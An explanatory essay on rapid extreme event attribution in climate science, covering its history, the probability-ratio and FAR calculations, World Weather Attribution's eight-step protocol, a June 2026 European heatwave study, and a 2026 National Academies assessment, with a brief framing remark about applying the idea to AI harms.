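# Rapid extreme event attribution: how single disasters are tied to slow hazards, and whether it could work for AI

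## What event attribution is and where it came from

Extreme event attribution is a branch of climate science that estimates how far a background change, nearly always human-caused climate change, altered the likelihood or intensity of a particular event, such as a heatwave, flood or storm. The field is about twenty years old. Its first study, on the European summer of 2003, came out more than a year after the heat had passed. Some groups now publish within days, while newspapers are still covering the disaster, and these rapid studies have drawn interest from well outside climate science. Climate change is slow and hard to see, but if scientists can quickly and honestly link it to a visible disaster such as a flooded town, the public might come to worry about it roughly in proportion to the danger. The same reasoning could apply to artificial intelligence (AI), whose harms also appear as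 scattered incidents with several causes each, provided that the reasoning holds for climate and the calculation carries over to AI.

### Diffuse hazards and the news

A diffuse hazard is a danger whose harm spreads over time, places and people, so that no single moment shows it. Global warming is an example. David Parker of the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, examined night-time air temperatures from stations around the world and found a warming of about 0.19 °C per decade between 1950 and 2000, according to the press release *Human Activity to Blame For 2003 Heatwave* (2004). People don't feel a change that small, but they do feel hot summers and floods. Because these happened long before people burned large amounts of coal, natural variation in the weather could also explain any one of them.

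News organisations cover slow hazards badly, and communication researchers worked out some of the reasons decades ago. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge studied Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus for *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965). They argued that an event is more likely to become news when it unfolds at about the pace at which the medium publishes. A murder can take place between two issues of a daily paper, but building a dam takes much longer, so readers hear about the dam when it opens. By that standard, a warming trend unfolds too slowly to become news easily, and a heatwave is the closest it comes to a reportable event.

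The American political scientist Shanto Iyengar described a further difficulty in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). He distinguished episodic framing, which presents a particular case (one poor family, one robbery), from thematic framing, which presents the general conditions behind such cases. American television news was mostly episodic. In Iyengar's experiments, people who watched episodic reports about poverty tended to hold the poor responsible for it, while people who watched thematic reports placed more responsibility on society and government. The size of the effect varied by issue, and Iyengar did not test climate change, so applying the result to floods requires some extrapolation. Flood coverage is often episodic too, showing a rescued family and reporting the height of the river without mentioning rainfall over the past fifty years.

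An attribution result is a thematic fact, about a wider trend, that is short enough to include in an episodic story about one disaster. Myles Allen, the Oxford climate physicist who did most to start the field, explained the appeal in Scientific American's *Scientists Can Now Blame Individual Natural Disasters on Climate Change*. He said that the public and many policymakers do not take hundred-year forecasts very seriously and care far more about what is happening now and why.

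### "You can't attribute a single event"

For years climate scientists would not attribute individual storms or heatwaves to climate change. They usually said that climate change may well make such events more frequent, but that nobody could blame it for any one of them. They were still establishing whether humans were causing the warming itself. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, concluded that it could not yet attribute even a large part of the observed global warming to greenhouse gases, as Tandon (2024) recounts in *Q&A*. By 2001 the panel could report consistent evidence of a human signal in the previous 35 to 50 years, but this evidence concerned long-term records rather than individual events.

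There were decent reasons for the stock answer, and an official British inquiry set them out. After the floods of October and November 2000, the Centre for Ecology and Hydrology and the Met Office spent four months investigating whether climate change was responsible, and reported in DEFRA's *To what degree can the October/November 2000 flood events be attributed* (2001). September to December 2000 was the wettest period of four consecutive months for England and Wales in a record that starts in 1766. The investigators nonetheless held that nobody could attribute a single flood or spell of rain to climate change "by looking only at that event", because the processes behind a flood are complex and chance plays a large part in them. Their climate model produced more frequent rainfall extremes for the present than for 1860, but the change was small compared with natural variability. Global models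 of the time also divided the planet into squares about 300 km across, too coarse to capture the structure of a storm, so the investigators used a finer regional model. They concluded that the pattern of heavier rain was consistent with predictions of human-induced climate change, but that nobody could yet say how much climate change had contributed to these floods.

Two qualifications in that verdict turned out to matter. The phrase "by looking only at that event" left room for comparing the event with others of the same kind, and the word "yet" left room for better models.

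### From cause to odds

In January 2003 the Thames was about 30 centimetres from Allen's kitchen door. A Met Office representative said on the radio that global warming might make floods like this more frequent, but that it was impossible to attribute this one to past emissions. While the water was still rising, Allen wrote a reply for *Nature*, *Liability for climate change* (Allen, 2003), asking whether such attribution would always be impossible in principle, or only for the time being, given how little scientists understood about the climate system.

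Allen was interested in legal liability from the start. The article's subtitle is about whether it will ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate, and Allen imagined class actions with up to six billion plaintiffs. A court would want to know what share of the damage emitters were responsible for. Scientific American quotes Allen's rule for working this out: if past emissions have made a flood ten times more likely, and the flood happens, they account for 90% of the damage.

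To get there he had to change the question from whether climate change caused a flood to how much it altered the odds of a flood like it. The first question has no good answer, because a similar flood could have happened anyway, but the second does, at least in principle. Doctors and courts had already made the same change with tobacco. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution*, by scientists from the rapid-study group World Weather Attribution, says that climate change influences extreme weather probabilistically, as smoking influences lung cancer. People who never smoked get lung cancer too, and nobody can prove that cigarettes caused a given patient's cancer. Plaintiffs still brought class actions against the tobacco companies based on evidence that smoking raises the risk.

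Allen himself pointed out a weakness in the smoking analogy in Resilience's *Climate change culprits could face court* (2004), a repost of a New Scientist report. Epidemiologists measured the risk of smoking by following large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Climate scientists have only one Earth, so they have to simulate the comparison group, and their answer can be no better than their simulation of a planet that nobody has ever observed.

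### Two worlds and a ratio

Scientists call the world as it would have been without the factor under study, here human greenhouse gas emissions, the counterfactual world. The calculation needs P1, the probability of the event in the actual world, and P0, its probability in the counterfactual world. "The event" has to mean a class of events, such as any summer at least as hot as some threshold, because the exact weather of one year will never recur in either world.

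From these come the two standard measures. The probability ratio is the simpler one:

probability ratio = P1 / P0

The fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is the share of the event's present probability that is due to the factor studied. IPCC (2007) gives it, following Allen, as

FAR = 1 − P0 / P1

New Scientist reported simulations suggesting that a summer like that of the 2003 heatwave could now be expected in Europe about once in 250 years, and less than once in 1,000 years without the extra greenhouse gases. If we treat the second figure as exactly once in 1,000, then P1 is 0.004 per year and P0 is 0.001. The probability ratio is 0.004 / 0.001 = 4, and the FAR is 1 − 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.75, or 75%.

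The 75% means that in a thousand summers of the present climate one would expect four like this, and that one of the four would have been expected even without the emissions. It does not mean that emissions supplied three-quarters of the heat. Nobody can tell which of the four would have happened anyway. Allen compared the situation to a die loaded to come up six. When several sixes turn up, he said in the Met Office press release, "it makes no sense to ask which of these are due to the loading", though one can still apportion blame for the change in risk.

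The FAR also rises more slowly as the ratio increases. Doubling the probability gives a FAR of 50%, a fourfold increase gives 75%, and a tenfold increase gives 90%, the figure in Allen's flood rule. By one study's estimate, climate change made the French heatwave of summer 2019 about 100 times more likely, which gives a FAR of 99%. When P0 is zero, the FAR is 100%, meaning the event could not have happened in the counterfactual world. Researchers first reported such results in the Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society in December 2017, for three events of 2016, including that year's record global temperature.

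The figures of 250 and 1,000 years are return periods. A return period is the average time between events at least as extreme as the one observed, and for yearly events it is one divided by the annual probability. Dividing 1,000 by 250 gives the probability ratio again. The DEFRA investigators noted that a return period is a long-run average, so the actual gaps can be much shorter or longer. The UK's first day above 40 °C, in July 2022, had a return period of about 1,000 years, according to the analysis that Tandon describes, which means the chance of such a day in any one year of the present climate is about one in a thousand. Return periods change as the climate does. Peter Stott of the Met Office expected that by the middle of this century every other summer could be hotter than that of 2003, which would cut a return period of 250 years to about two.

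### The heatwave of 2003

Allen's article appeared in late winter, and that summer gave him a test case. It was probably Europe's hottest season since at least 1500, with tens of thousands of deaths. IPCC (2007) reported that average temperatures for June to August were in places up to five standard deviations above the long-term mean, which made the summer extremely unlikely under the climate of the time.

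In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) asked how human influence had affected the risk of such a heatwave. They considered it ill-posed to ask the older question of whether human influence had caused the heatwave "in a simple deterministic sense", because almost any such weather might have occurred by chance in an unmodified climate.

They first decided what counted as the event. They averaged the temperature across a large region, covering much of continental Europe and the Mediterranean, over the whole summer, which gave one number for each year. They set the threshold at 1.6 °C above the average for 1961 to 1990. Only the summer of 2003 had passed it since the instrumental record began in 1851.

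Next they compared the observed record with simulations from HadCM3, a global climate model built at the Met Office's Hadley Centre. Some simulations included human influence, mainly greenhouse gases but also other pollutants, while others had only natural influences such as volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Natural influences alone could not explain why the region's summers had warmed, and the team concluded that human activity had likely contributed.

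The team then took a new step, using the model to estimate how often summers in the climate of the 1990s would pass the threshold with human influence and how often without it. They had no experiment designed for this. *Statement of Resource Person*, Allen's (2018) testimony to a Philippine human rights inquiry, describes the simulations as "repurposed" from existing climate research. Because the team could not determine the human contribution exactly from either the model or the record, they got a range of estimates for each probability and, from these, a range for the FAR.

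Stott, Stone and Allen concluded, with more than 90% confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk of a summer above the threshold, which corresponds to a FAR of at least 0.5. Their best estimate was a fourfold increase, based on an average FAR of 0.75. Encyclopédie de l'Environnement's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives the range as 2 to 10, or a FAR of 0.5 to 0.9. Stott also gave the press the figure of four, but Allen wrote in openDemocracy that the true factor was probably between six and ten. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Heat wave risk rising with emissions* (2004), Daithi Stone said he was surprised by the strength of the human signature and of the statistical confidence, which hardly changed when the team allowed for the uncertainties they knew of in the model runs.

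The lower bound mattered legally because once a factor has doubled the odds of an event, it accounts for at least half of the present risk. In openDemocracy, Allen described a factor of two as the level at which a court might conclude that victims deserve compensation. He added that many victims of climate change, unlike most smokers, had little choice in the matter. Allen and the barrister Richard Lord discussed the legal point in a commentary in the same issue of Nature, *Who will pay for the damaging consequences of climate change?*

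The study's model worked on a grid of about 250 km over Europe, so its results hold only for averages over a large area and a whole season, as the Oxford University lecture slide *Conclusions of Stott et al, 2004, study of the 2003 European heat-wave* acknowledges. The study gives no figure for the first half of August, when the heat was most intense, or for Paris or any other city. It also does not address dry soils, which can make a short heatwave hotter and which a finer model would have to represent.

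The team also assumed that warming had shifted the whole range of European summers upwards without widening it. The IPCC cited some evidence that summers had become slightly more variable between 1961 and 2004, and a wider range would also make extreme summers more common. It also mentioned that slow swings in the Atlantic Ocean may have contributed to Europe's warm summers. The finding that the odds had gone up still stands, but the exact factor is much less certain than "four times more likely" suggests, and the team was right to lead with "at least doubled".

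According to Allen, other scientists did not find the paper especially controversial, and many thought the result rather obvious. Yet three years later the IPCC still held that nobody can attribute an individual extreme event to an outside influence, though it allowed that a change in the probability of such events might be attributable. Allen had made much the same point with his dice analogy.

He and others also went back to the British floods of autumn 2000, which the official inquiry had declined to attribute. In *Anthropogenic Greenhouse Gas Contribution to Flood Risk in England and Wales*, Pall, Aina and colleagues (2011) fed the output of climate simulations into a model of how rain runs off into rivers. In nine out of ten cases, twentieth-century emissions had raised the risk of flooding by more than 20%, and in two out of three by more than 90%. Those thresholds correspond to probability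 ratios of 1.2 and 1.9, or FARs of about 17% and 47%. The result is much less precise than the one for the heatwave, as one would expect for rain, but the team had answered the question that the investigators left open in 2001. This time the team ran large sets of simulations specifically to compare the two worlds, an approach that Allen says has been the de facto standard ever since.

### World Weather Attribution

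The estimate for the floods took a decade to produce. That was an extreme case, but analysis, writing and peer review can ordinarily take months or years, and by then news coverage has long since ended. Meanwhile, the number of studies was growing. The American Meteorological Society began to publish a yearly collection of them with its annual climate report, starting with six. Friederike Otto, then at Oxford, explained the growth more by better climate models than by any change of philosophy.

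Otto and the Dutch climate scientist Geert Jan van Oldenborgh led the attempt to close the gap. They and their partners started World Weather Attribution in late 2014, after scientists in the field had concluded that the method was ready for routine use, and the group began work in 2015. World Weather Attribution's *WWA history* lists universities, national weather and climate institutes and the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre among the partners. Otto says there that the aim was to give decision makers, the public and the media "early, science-based answers" about whether and how much global warming had contributed to an event. Maarten van Aalst of the Climate Centre added that "we don't know" and "there is no significant trend" are valid findings too.

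World Weather Attribution's founders wrote in 2021 that publishing within days or weeks lets them reach their audience "when the interest is highest and results most relevant". Nikos Christidis of the Met Office, who was working on a similar service, said that people ask after every catastrophe whether it was climate change, and that unqualified people will answer if the experts stay silent. To publish that quickly, World Weather Attribution posts each analysis on its own website before any journal has peer reviewed it. The group relies on its methods having already been peer reviewed, even though the individual study has not.

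## How a rapid study reaches its number

World Weather Attribution's peer-reviewed method has eight steps, from choosing a disaster to issuing a press release. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020) described it in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, after about two dozen studies of heat, cold, rain, drought and storms. After ten years of such work, World Weather Attribution (2024) reported that the underlying idea had not changed, although scientists could by then apply it to more types of event.

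### Choosing the event and defining it

The first step after news of a disaster is to decide, in writing, whether to study it. In their protocol, Philip and colleagues want that decision to depend on how severe the impacts were, never on the result the team expects. A team can set thresholds for deaths or people affected, or it can respond to requests, for instance from a national weather service. Thresholds based only on absolute losses would favour countries with large populations or economies, so Philip and colleagues recommend using percentage losses as well.

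Some bias remains even under a strict rule for choosing events. If climate change has made a type of event rarer, fewer occur and scientists study fewer of them. A collection of attribution studies therefore over-represents events that have become more common, even if every study in it is correct.

The team also has to decide whether a study is feasible. A study needs a long enough weather record, models that can represent this kind of event, a peer-reviewed method, local partners, and enough people and time for the remaining steps.

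In step two, the team turns the heatwave or flood into one number that it can compare across years. To do this, it chooses a variable, an area, a duration and a season. One study used the lowest three-year average rainfall around Cape Town, and another used the highest three-day rainfall at stations along the US Gulf Coast. The value observed in the disaster becomes the threshold, and the team asks how the probability of crossing it has changed.

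Ideally, the definition of an event reflects how it harms people. If heat in India mainly hurts people who work outdoors, the afternoon temperature is an obvious choice. In Europe the victims are more often elderly people indoors, and long heatwaves do more damage, so a three-day average may fit better. For droughts in São Paulo and Cape Town, the teams used the areas that supply those cities with water. Sometimes the data don't allow the ideal choice. An hour of rain from a thunderstorm can cause a flash flood, but most records and models cannot resolve a single hour, so scientists usually use the day's total instead.

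These decisions affect the answer, and *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* acknowledges that the same is true of every step of the method. Averaging over a large area smooths out local noise while keeping the warming trend, which raises the probability ratio. Choosing the place and days with the most unusual weather gives a very long return period. Either definition can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one the team used to interpret a figure such as "a one-in-500-year event".

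### Fitting a curve to the record

Step three uses the record of past values, ideally 150 years of consistent measurements, to find the event's return period today. It also gives a first estimate of the probability ratio and of the intensity change, which is how much hotter, wetter or stronger an equally rare event is now.

Real records are rarely that good. The temperature series from De Bilt in the Netherlands had an artificial jump of 2 °C around 1950 until meteorologists corrected it. At another station, a misplaced decimal point produced a reading of 660 mm of rain in one day.

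To look for a change, the team fits a curve to all the yearly extremes, assuming that the moderate ones follow the same pattern as the severe one. The team does this because simply counting how often the threshold was passed in the early and late parts of the record would reveal almost nothing about a record-breaking event, since the count is zero until the disaster. *On the attribution of weather events to climate change* (2023), which tests World Weather Attribution's approach, notes that, more generally, the record is often no longer than the return period being estimated.

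For yearly maxima the usual curve is the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which describes the largest value in a large batch of values, such as the hottest day of each year. The probability that a year's maximum stays at or below x is

P(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

and the probability of exceeding x is one minus that. The location μ is roughly the maximum in an ordinary year, and the scale σ is a measure of how much the maxima vary. The shape ξ determines the tail. When it is zero, the curve is called a Gumbel distribution, and extremes become steadily rarer without ever becoming impossible. A positive shape makes the tail heavier. With a negative shape the curve stops at an upper limit, μ − σ/ξ, and anything above that has a probability of zero. Heatwaves usually have a negative shape, while heavy rain usually has a shape near zero or above it.

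Climate change enters when the team lets the curve depend on the global mean surface temperature, T, measured as a departure from some baseline. Four-year smoothing removes most of the effect of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. For heat, the whole curve slides along the temperature axis:

μ = μ0 + αT, with σ and ξ constant

Here α is how many degrees local extremes warm for each degree of global warming. The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* illustrates this by plotting the hottest day of each year at London Heathrow against global warming and drawing a straight line through the points. The GEV fit also estimates how far individual years can deviate from such a line.

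Sliding would not work for rain, since it could produce negative rainfall. Warmer air can also hold more moisture, and the amount rises roughly exponentially with temperature. The team therefore multiplies both location and scale by the same factor:

μ = μ0 exp(αT/μ0), σ = σ0 exp(αT/μ0)

This is why studies give the intensity change in degrees for heat and as a percentage for rain.

The team evaluates the fitted curve at today's global temperature, T1, to get P1, and at the late nineteenth-century temperature, T0, to get P0, which approximates the probability in the counterfactual world. For heat, the change in intensity is α(T1 − T0).

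Philip and colleagues illustrate the rain version with the downpour that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016. Using records from 19 long-running stations, scientists found a return period of about 500 years. The probability of such a downpour had risen by a factor of 2.8 (95% range 1.7 to 3.8) and its intensity by 17% (10% to 21%). To get such ranges, a team repeats the fit about a thousand times on random resamples of the record.

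Under the protocol, researchers generally leave the disaster itself out of the fit. They are only doing the study because the disaster happened, so including it would bias the trend upwards. But they reject any curve under which it could not have happened.

### A toy heatwave

An invented example shows how the shape parameter can affect the result. Suppose a town reaches 40 °C, and its yearly maximum temperature has a location parameter of 35 °C in today's climate and 33 °C in the preindustrial climate, with a scale parameter of 1.5 °C in both.

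With a Gumbel tail, the event lies (40 − 35)/1.5 = 3.33 scale units above today's location. That gives P1 = 1 − exp(−e^−3.33) = 0.035, or about once in 29 years. In the preindustrial climate, the same event lies 4.67 units above the location, so P0 is 0.0094, or about once in 107 years. The probability ratio, P1/P0, is 3.7.

If the tail is bounded instead, with a shape of −0.2, the square bracket in the formula becomes 1 − 0.2 × 3.33 = 0.333 for today's climate. Its fifth power, 0.0041, is very nearly P1 and corresponds to once in 244 years. For the preindustrial climate the bracket is only 0.067, and its fifth power is about 0.0000013, or once in 759,000 years. The ratio is now about 3,100, although the town, the temperature and the amount of warming are the same as before.

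The upper limit causes the difference. It is 42.5 °C today but was 40.5 °C in the preindustrial climate, so a 40 °C day lies just under the old limit, where probabilities fall towards zero very quickly. Moving the event by half a degree either way makes this plain:

| Temperature reached | Tail | Return period now | Return period before | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.5 °C | Gumbel | 21 years | 77 years | 3.7 |
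| 39.5 °C | Bounded | 98 years | 23,700 years | 240 |
| 40 °C | Gumbel | 29 years | 107 years | 3.7 |
| 40 °C | Bounded | 244 years | 759,000 years | 3,100 |
| 40.5 °C | Gumbel | 40 years | 149 years | 3.8 |
| 40.5 °C | Bounded | 742 years | Never | Infinite |

The intensity change is 2 °C in every row. An equally rare day in the cooler climate would have been 2 °C cooler, whatever the shape of the tail.

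When scientists write that a heatwave would have been "virtually impossible without climate change", they usually mean that the observed temperature lies above the fitted limit for the cooler climate, or very close to it. In 2018, for example, De Bilt broke its record for the hottest daily average by 1.6 °C. The new record, 29.7 °C, was far above the fitted limit for 1900, so the probability ratio was formally infinite. Philip and colleagues preferred to call the event extremely unlikely around 1900, because the infinity depends on the assumptions behind the fitted curve. The return period in the current climate was also uncertain, at "very roughly" 300 years, with a 95% range of anything above 30 years.

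The caution is sensible because a century of yearly maxima contains very few values near the limit. It therefore reveals little about the shape of the tail, and the ratio can depend heavily on that shape. The intensity change depends on α, which every year in the record helps to estimate. This makes it steadier than the ratio, and the better number to look at first when a study of heat reports a ratio in the hundreds or thousands. But it is steady partly because the fit assumes that the most extreme days warm by the same amount as ordinary yearly maxima. Some teams have checked this assumption against large sets of simulations and found that it held well.

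### Bringing in the climate models

The fitted curve shows that extremes have changed along with global temperature, but not why. Irrigation, air pollution or a change in land use could also produce a local trend. To separate their effects from those of greenhouse gases, the team needs models that simulate the physics of the climate.

In step four, the team gathers as many climate models as it can and keeps those fit for studying this event. Some fail because their grid is too coarse. For example, a model with a resolution of 200 km cannot represent a tropical cyclone whose features are 25 km across. The team then fits the same type of curve to each model's output and checks whether its scale and shape agree with the observed ones, within the uncertainties. It also checks whether the model produces the extremes for the right physical reasons, though according to the protocol this can be tested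 only partly.

Some models fail these tests. For the hottest afternoons in India, the available models simulated strong warming, while the observations showed no trend. The models left out irrigation and probably underestimated the effect of air pollution, both of which had held temperatures down, so the scientists decided not to use them. In a study of southern Europe's summer 2017 heatwave, the models exaggerated the variability of extreme temperatures over much of the Balkans, so the team could not make a formal attribution there. If fewer than two models pass, Philip and colleagues do not accept the result as robust. A pass is weaker evidence when the observations are noisy, because wide uncertainty ranges overlap more easily.

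In step five the team calculates the probability ratio and the intensity change in each surviving model. One way is to compare simulations of the two worlds, as Allen proposed in 2003. Researchers did this for the rain that Storm Desmond brought to northern England and Scotland in December 2015. They had enough simulations not to need a fitted curve, and found that rain expected once in five years today would have fallen about once in ten years without human influence. The other way is to take simulations that run continuously from the nineteenth century to the present and analyse them like the observed record. For a 2016 drought in Kenya, 16 such runs of one model gave a probability ratio of 1.4 for rainfall that low.

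Models are often somewhat too wet or too cool, so the threshold from the real event may be wrong for a model. Researchers usually correct for this by matching events by rarity. In August 2017, the Brahmaputra basin, whose river flooded Bangladesh, received an average of 14.2 mm of rain a day over ten days, which had a return period of about 11 years. In one model, rain with that return period came to 16.9 mm a day, so the team used 16.9 mm as that model's threshold. Models matched this way can't provide an independent estimate of how rare the event is today, so that estimate comes from the observations alone.

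In step six, the team combines the observed and modelled results into one estimate. It first converts them to a common starting point, often 1900, and then checks whether they differ by more than chance variation in the weather would explain. If they don't, it takes a weighted average; otherwise, it widens the uncertainty range to reflect the disagreement between models. When the observed and modelled trends are incompatible, the team has to report that it cannot attribute the event. This happened with the winds of Storm Friederike, which hit Europe in January 2018. For such winter storms, changes in the roughness of the land surface seem to matter much more than climate change.

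Improvements to this step were expected when the protocol was written. *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution* (Otto, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) later set out a method that combines the numbers with qualitative evidence, such as known physical processes. A team can then use scientific knowledge that goes beyond a short record, but the final statement also includes some expert judgement.

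### Vulnerability, exposure and the announcement

The result of step six concerns only the weather. In step seven, the team examines exposure (who and what was in the way) and vulnerability (how easily they came to harm). It draws on official disaster information, published research and people with local knowledge, and usually produces a written assessment without a number. This assessment can change how readers interpret the whole study. During the São Paulo drought of 2014 and 2015, scientists found no trend towards lower rainfall over the area that supplies the city, but the number of users and water use per person had grown until demand exceeded what the system could provide.

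Philip and colleagues separate this assessment from the probability calculation because vulnerability can change faster than the climate. Excess deaths from high temperatures more than halved in Paris and Barcelona after authorities introduced heat plans in response to the summer of 2003, and a calculation that held vulnerability constant would not reflect that drop.

Step eight is communication. The team writes a scientific report detailed enough for another scientist to reproduce the results and, depending on the audience, a short summary and a press release. The protocol allows for four outcomes:

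- Climate change made the event more likely, as with the Louisiana rain.
- Climate change made it less likely. Cold like that of Peru's winter in 2013 used to occur between 4 and 50 times more often.
- The team found no change. For the Ethiopian drought of 2015 the range ran from 0.3 to 5 times as likely, which rules out only larger changes in either direction.
- The team cannot tell, as with the heat of 2017 in southern Europe.

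The protocol recommends that teams put the same effort into publicising all four kinds of finding, since otherwise the public would hear mainly about the positive ones.

They also advise against publishing only a lower bound, such as the "at least doubled" that Stott and colleagues led with in 2004, because they found that most popular accounts dropped "at least" and readers mistook the minimum for the best estimate. Yet they recommend emphasising the lower bound for heatwaves near the upper limit, where it is the more stable figure. A team can follow both pieces of advice by publishing the whole range, although a headline has room for only one number.

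### Why it takes only days

Much of the slow work is done before the disaster. The methods have been peer reviewed, and climate centres have already run many of the simulations. A group can also agree on its selection criteria in advance, find partners, and prepare a template for each of the four outcomes. Philip and colleagues considered heat and large-scale rainfall routine enough for a permanent service to handle, with only limited adjustments for each event.

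Teams have to wait for the event before they can define it, do the fit, test the models, synthesize the results and assess vulnerability. They can shorten this stage by using forecasts for days still to come. The main scientific drawback of speed is a more limited choice of models, because a team with only a week has to choose partly from the simulations it can get quickly.

### The western European heatwave of June 2026

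In mid-June 2026 an area of high pressure stalled over western Europe and drew in hot air from North Africa. Heat began to build in southern France on 13 June. World Weather Attribution dates the heatwave itself from 18 June and released its analysis eight days later, on 26 June, while the UK was still setting temperature records. The group's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) called the heatwave the most severe ever recorded over the region studied. That finding was based on a three-day forecast of average peak temperatures, according to Euronews' *Western Europe recorded hottest June as heatwaves surge, EU's climate monitor says* (2026).

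The team defined the event as the three hottest June days and the three hottest June nights, averaged over the most affected area. That area covered France, the UK, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark, and parts of Spain, Italy, Norway and Sweden, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). They also looked separately at 19 capital cities and at a measure of heat stress that includes humidity. On that measure, about 45% of 854 European cities had broken their records or were about to.

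The team compared today's climate with climates people could remember, instead of the usual preindustrial one. Human activity has warmed the world by about 1.4 °C. The team chose 1976 and 2003 because both years had famous heatwaves, and used a world 1.1 °C cooler than today's to represent 1976 and one 0.6 °C cooler to represent 2003.

| | Cooler in June 1976 by | Cooler in June 2003 by | Less likely in 2003 by a factor of |
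|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest three days | 3.5 °C | 2 °C | About 10 |
| Hottest three nights | 2.4 °C | 1.3 °C | More than 100 |

The temperature differences fit the sliding curve closely. Dividing 3.5 by 1.1, or 2 by 0.6, gives a little over 3 °C of local warming per degree of global warming. For the nights, both comparisons give about 2.2 °C. World Weather Attribution reports that the hottest days are warming about three times as fast as the global average, and the nights about twice as fast. *Anthropogenic climate change amplified the June 2026 Western European heatwave* (Zanchi, Holmberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the weather with similar pressure patterns in the past and found warming of up to 2.5 °C since 1950–1987.

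The odds of such hot nights changed far more than the odds of such hot days, even though the nights warmed less. The toy example suggests how this can happen. The ratio depends on the size of the shift relative to the normal year-to-year spread, and on how close the event comes to the upper limit. If hot nights vary less than hot days, a smaller shift can change their odds more.

Press reports of the ratio also varied. *Europe is warming twice as fast as the rest of the planet* (St. John, 2026) reported that the heat was 200 times more likely than 20 years earlier, without separating days from nights. The Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *Europe’s heatwave ‘virtually impossible’ without climate change, scientists say* (2026), gave a factor of 100 and correctly applied it to the nights.

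The "virtually impossible" in that headline comes from the comparison with 1976. Theodore Keeping of Imperial College London, who led the study, told St. John that "we would have expected to have never seen this event in the 1976 climate". The world had already warmed by about 0.3 °C by 1976, so the conclusion should hold even more strongly for a world without human emissions. World Weather Attribution found such temperatures virtually impossible for June in the 1976 climate, but only "highly unlikely" for the year as a whole. Many capitals can now expect similar heat regularly at some point in the summer.

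How the team used climate models is less clear. Carbon Brief describes a comparison of simulated worlds, while St. John and Earth.Org's *Ongoing European Heatwave, Most Severe Ever Recorded, ‘Virtually Impossible’ 50 Years Ago* (2026) describes an analysis of observations and forecasts. A curve fitted to observations alone cannot separate the effect of greenhouse gases from other causes of a trend. If the team relied on such a curve, the case for blaming emissions would rest on the extensive earlier research into why Europe is warming.

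A July follow-up on England and Wales shows how much climate models can change the estimates. Barnes, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Climate change increases heat-health risks from 2026’s May and June heatwaves*, estimated that maximum temperatures in the two heatwaves would have been 3 to 4 °C lower without human-caused warming. In their climate models, warming raised those temperatures by only 1.4 to 1.8 °C and made such heatwaves 3 to 7 times more likely, a much weaker result than "virtually impossible" without warming.

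The team considers the model figures conservative, because the simulations cover changes only up to the recent past. That probably explains part of the gap. But Barnes and colleagues also estimate that the UK's peak temperatures have risen by 2 to 3 °C since 1976, during 1.1 °C of global warming. At that rate, the simulations would have to be missing about half a degree of global warming, and perhaps much more, to explain the whole gap. Any remaining gap would mean either that the models underestimate how fast Britain's hottest days are warming or that something besides greenhouse gases has helped to heat them.

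## Which results are reliable and which are disputed

Even with that gap, scientists attribute heatwaves more reliably than almost any other extreme weather, according to a July 2026 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, private nonprofit institutions that advise the government. The report is their second assessment of event attribution, ten years after the first. A committee of 14, chaired by the atmospheric scientist James Hurrell, wrote it. Oil-industry allies and Republican lawmakers called the assessment biased, while a prominent climate scientist thought parts of it were too timid.

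### Confidence by type of event

The committee was most confident about results for extreme heat and cold, and for other events that depend strongly on a warmer atmosphere, such as heavy rain over a large area, according to the National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026). It was least confident about severe convective storms, a category that includes thunderstorms and tornadoes. VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather* describes where the committee placed the other types:

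| Type of event | Confidence in attributing a single event | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat | Highest | It follows directly from warmer air |
| Extreme cold, large-scale heavy rain | High | Warmer air means milder cold and holds more moisture |
| Drought, tropical cyclones, wildfire | Middling | Warmth matters, but so do winds, soils and vegetation |
| Snow and ice, extratropical cyclones | Low | They depend heavily on the paths that storms take |
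| Severe convective storms | Lowest | They are too small for global models, and records are patchy |

For every type of extreme event, the committee was less confident about attributing a single event to climate change than about how climate change affects such events in general. It thought better models and records could narrow this gap.

The ranking arises mostly because scientists understand well how greenhouse gases change the temperature and moisture of the air, but much less well how they change its movement. Heat attribution has become so routine that the research group Climate Central maps automated estimates, as Claims Journal's *Scientists Affirm Climate Change Fuels Extreme Weather* (2026) reports. Hailstorms are harder to attribute because they depend on air movements within a few kilometres and may miss every weather station in the district.

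This order has changed very little since 2016, when the National Academies also had the most confidence in results for heat and cold, followed by drought and heavy rain. They had little or no confidence in results for severe convective storms or for extratropical cyclones, the large storms of the middle latitudes.

Accounts of the new report differ on tropical cyclones. *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave*, by Smiley, Singh and other committee members, lists cyclones among the events with relatively high confidence. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes or typhoons. The two accounts probably address different questions. Scientists can estimate how much extra rain a given hurricane drops because of warming, but they know far less about whether warming made that hurricane form or strike where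 it did. Hurricane Harvey dropped 50 inches of rain on parts of the Houston area in 2017, and research cited by Smiley and colleagues found that climate change had increased its rainfall by roughly 20% to 38%.

According to Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves*, the committee concluded that scientists can confidently attribute the hot, dry weather in which large wildfires spread. It had little confidence in attributing individual fires, which have many other drivers.

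Confidence also depends on where a disaster happens. Much of the Global South lacks long, consistent weather records, and the models perform less well there. A study of a drought in the Sahel may therefore be inconclusive, while a study of the same drought in Spain would have produced a numerical estimate. Some researchers call this a data injustice because it leaves many of the people most vulnerable to climate change without a result. A review led by Perkins-Kirkpatrick (2024) called for more studies and more local capacity in vulnerable regions.

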